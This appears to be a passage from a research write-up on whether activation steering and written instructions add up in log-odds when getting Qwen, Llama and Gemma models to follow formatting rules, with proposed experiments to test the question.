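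The adapter's results on wrapping rules look like the second row of the table. In Qwen, raising α from 0.5 to 1 increased compliance from 35.4% to 60.0% with the adapter alone but lowered it from 87.7% to 73.8% when the adapter was combined with the prompt. In Llama, compliance rose from 27.7% to 61.5% with the adapter alone and fell from 93.8% to 73.8% with the combination. If the stronger setting had raised the log-odds on every prompt, compliance would have risen in both conditions.

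Another possibility is that the log-odds still add on each prompt, but the adapter makes some prompts less likely to pass instead of more. Braun and colleagues found such reversals for about a third of individual questions. Many of those prompts would fail anyway without the written instruction, so the harm would be visible only when the instruction would otherwise make them pass.

### Examples and written rules are different evidence

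Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to examples, and a written rule may not act like a fixed number of examples. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of telling a model how often a coin lands heads, including a list of past tosses and a direct instruction. They measured the model's answer both from the probability it gave to heads as the next toss in the sequence and from its explicit estimate.

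A list of tosses affected next-toss predictions more than an instruction did, but it affected explicit estimates less. On a scale where 1 means following the information exactly, Qwen3-8B's next-toss prediction scored 0.45 with a list of 64 tosses and only 0.09 with an instruction. In the three smaller models, the explicit estimates scored between 0.02 and 0.32 with the list, and between 0.5 and 1 with an instruction. A single evidence term can't describe both sources unless it also depends on how the model has to answer.

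Li and colleagues also object that Bigelow and colleagues compare prompts and steering only by the current answer, which can be held more or less firmly. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 should both expect heads half the time. After one more head, a Bayesian observer with no initial preference would raise that estimate to 60% in the first case but only 51% in the second.

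In the two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses erased the effect of the steering vector, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. In Qwen3.8-27B, the effect persisted. A lasting shift in the prior odds should survive new evidence. However, some of these interventions edited only the last few tokens of the list, so steering at every token might have a more lasting effect. The equivalent test for a written constraint would be to add several answers that break the rule to the conversation and see whether the vector still helps.

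### Data that would separate the explanations

Repeated answers to the same prompt would be the most useful data. An experimenter could sample 50 answers to each of 100 prompts in all four conditions, choosing prompts whose pass rates are not close to 0% or 100%. Near a pass rate of 50%, the combined error in log-odds would be about 0.57 for one prompt and about 0.06 for the average over 100 prompts. That is precise enough to detect a loss much smaller than Gemma's, which is 1.8 of the expected 2.02. If the effects added up for individual prompts but not for the pooled pass rates, averaging would explain the gap.

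The same samples would distinguish real breakages from chance. If a prompt passes in 45 of 50 samples with the written instruction alone and in 20 of 50 with the vector added, the vector almost certainly caused the drop.

The experimenter could test for overlap by repeating the runs with a fixed vector and with the adapter, and recording how far each moves the activations with and without the written constraint. If the overlap comes from the threshold, the adapter should make smaller edits when the written constraint is present, and the overlap should disappear with the fixed vector. The runs would also need to cover several steering strengths, because Xu and colleagues' formula predicts that the effects add up when steering is weak but not when it is strong.

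Finally, an experiment could compare prompts that state a rule, such as "use only lowercase letters", with prompts that leave the rule unstated but show between 1 and 32 lowercase answers. If the vector's effect added to that of the examples but not to that of the stated rule, the theory would hold for examples but not for instructions.
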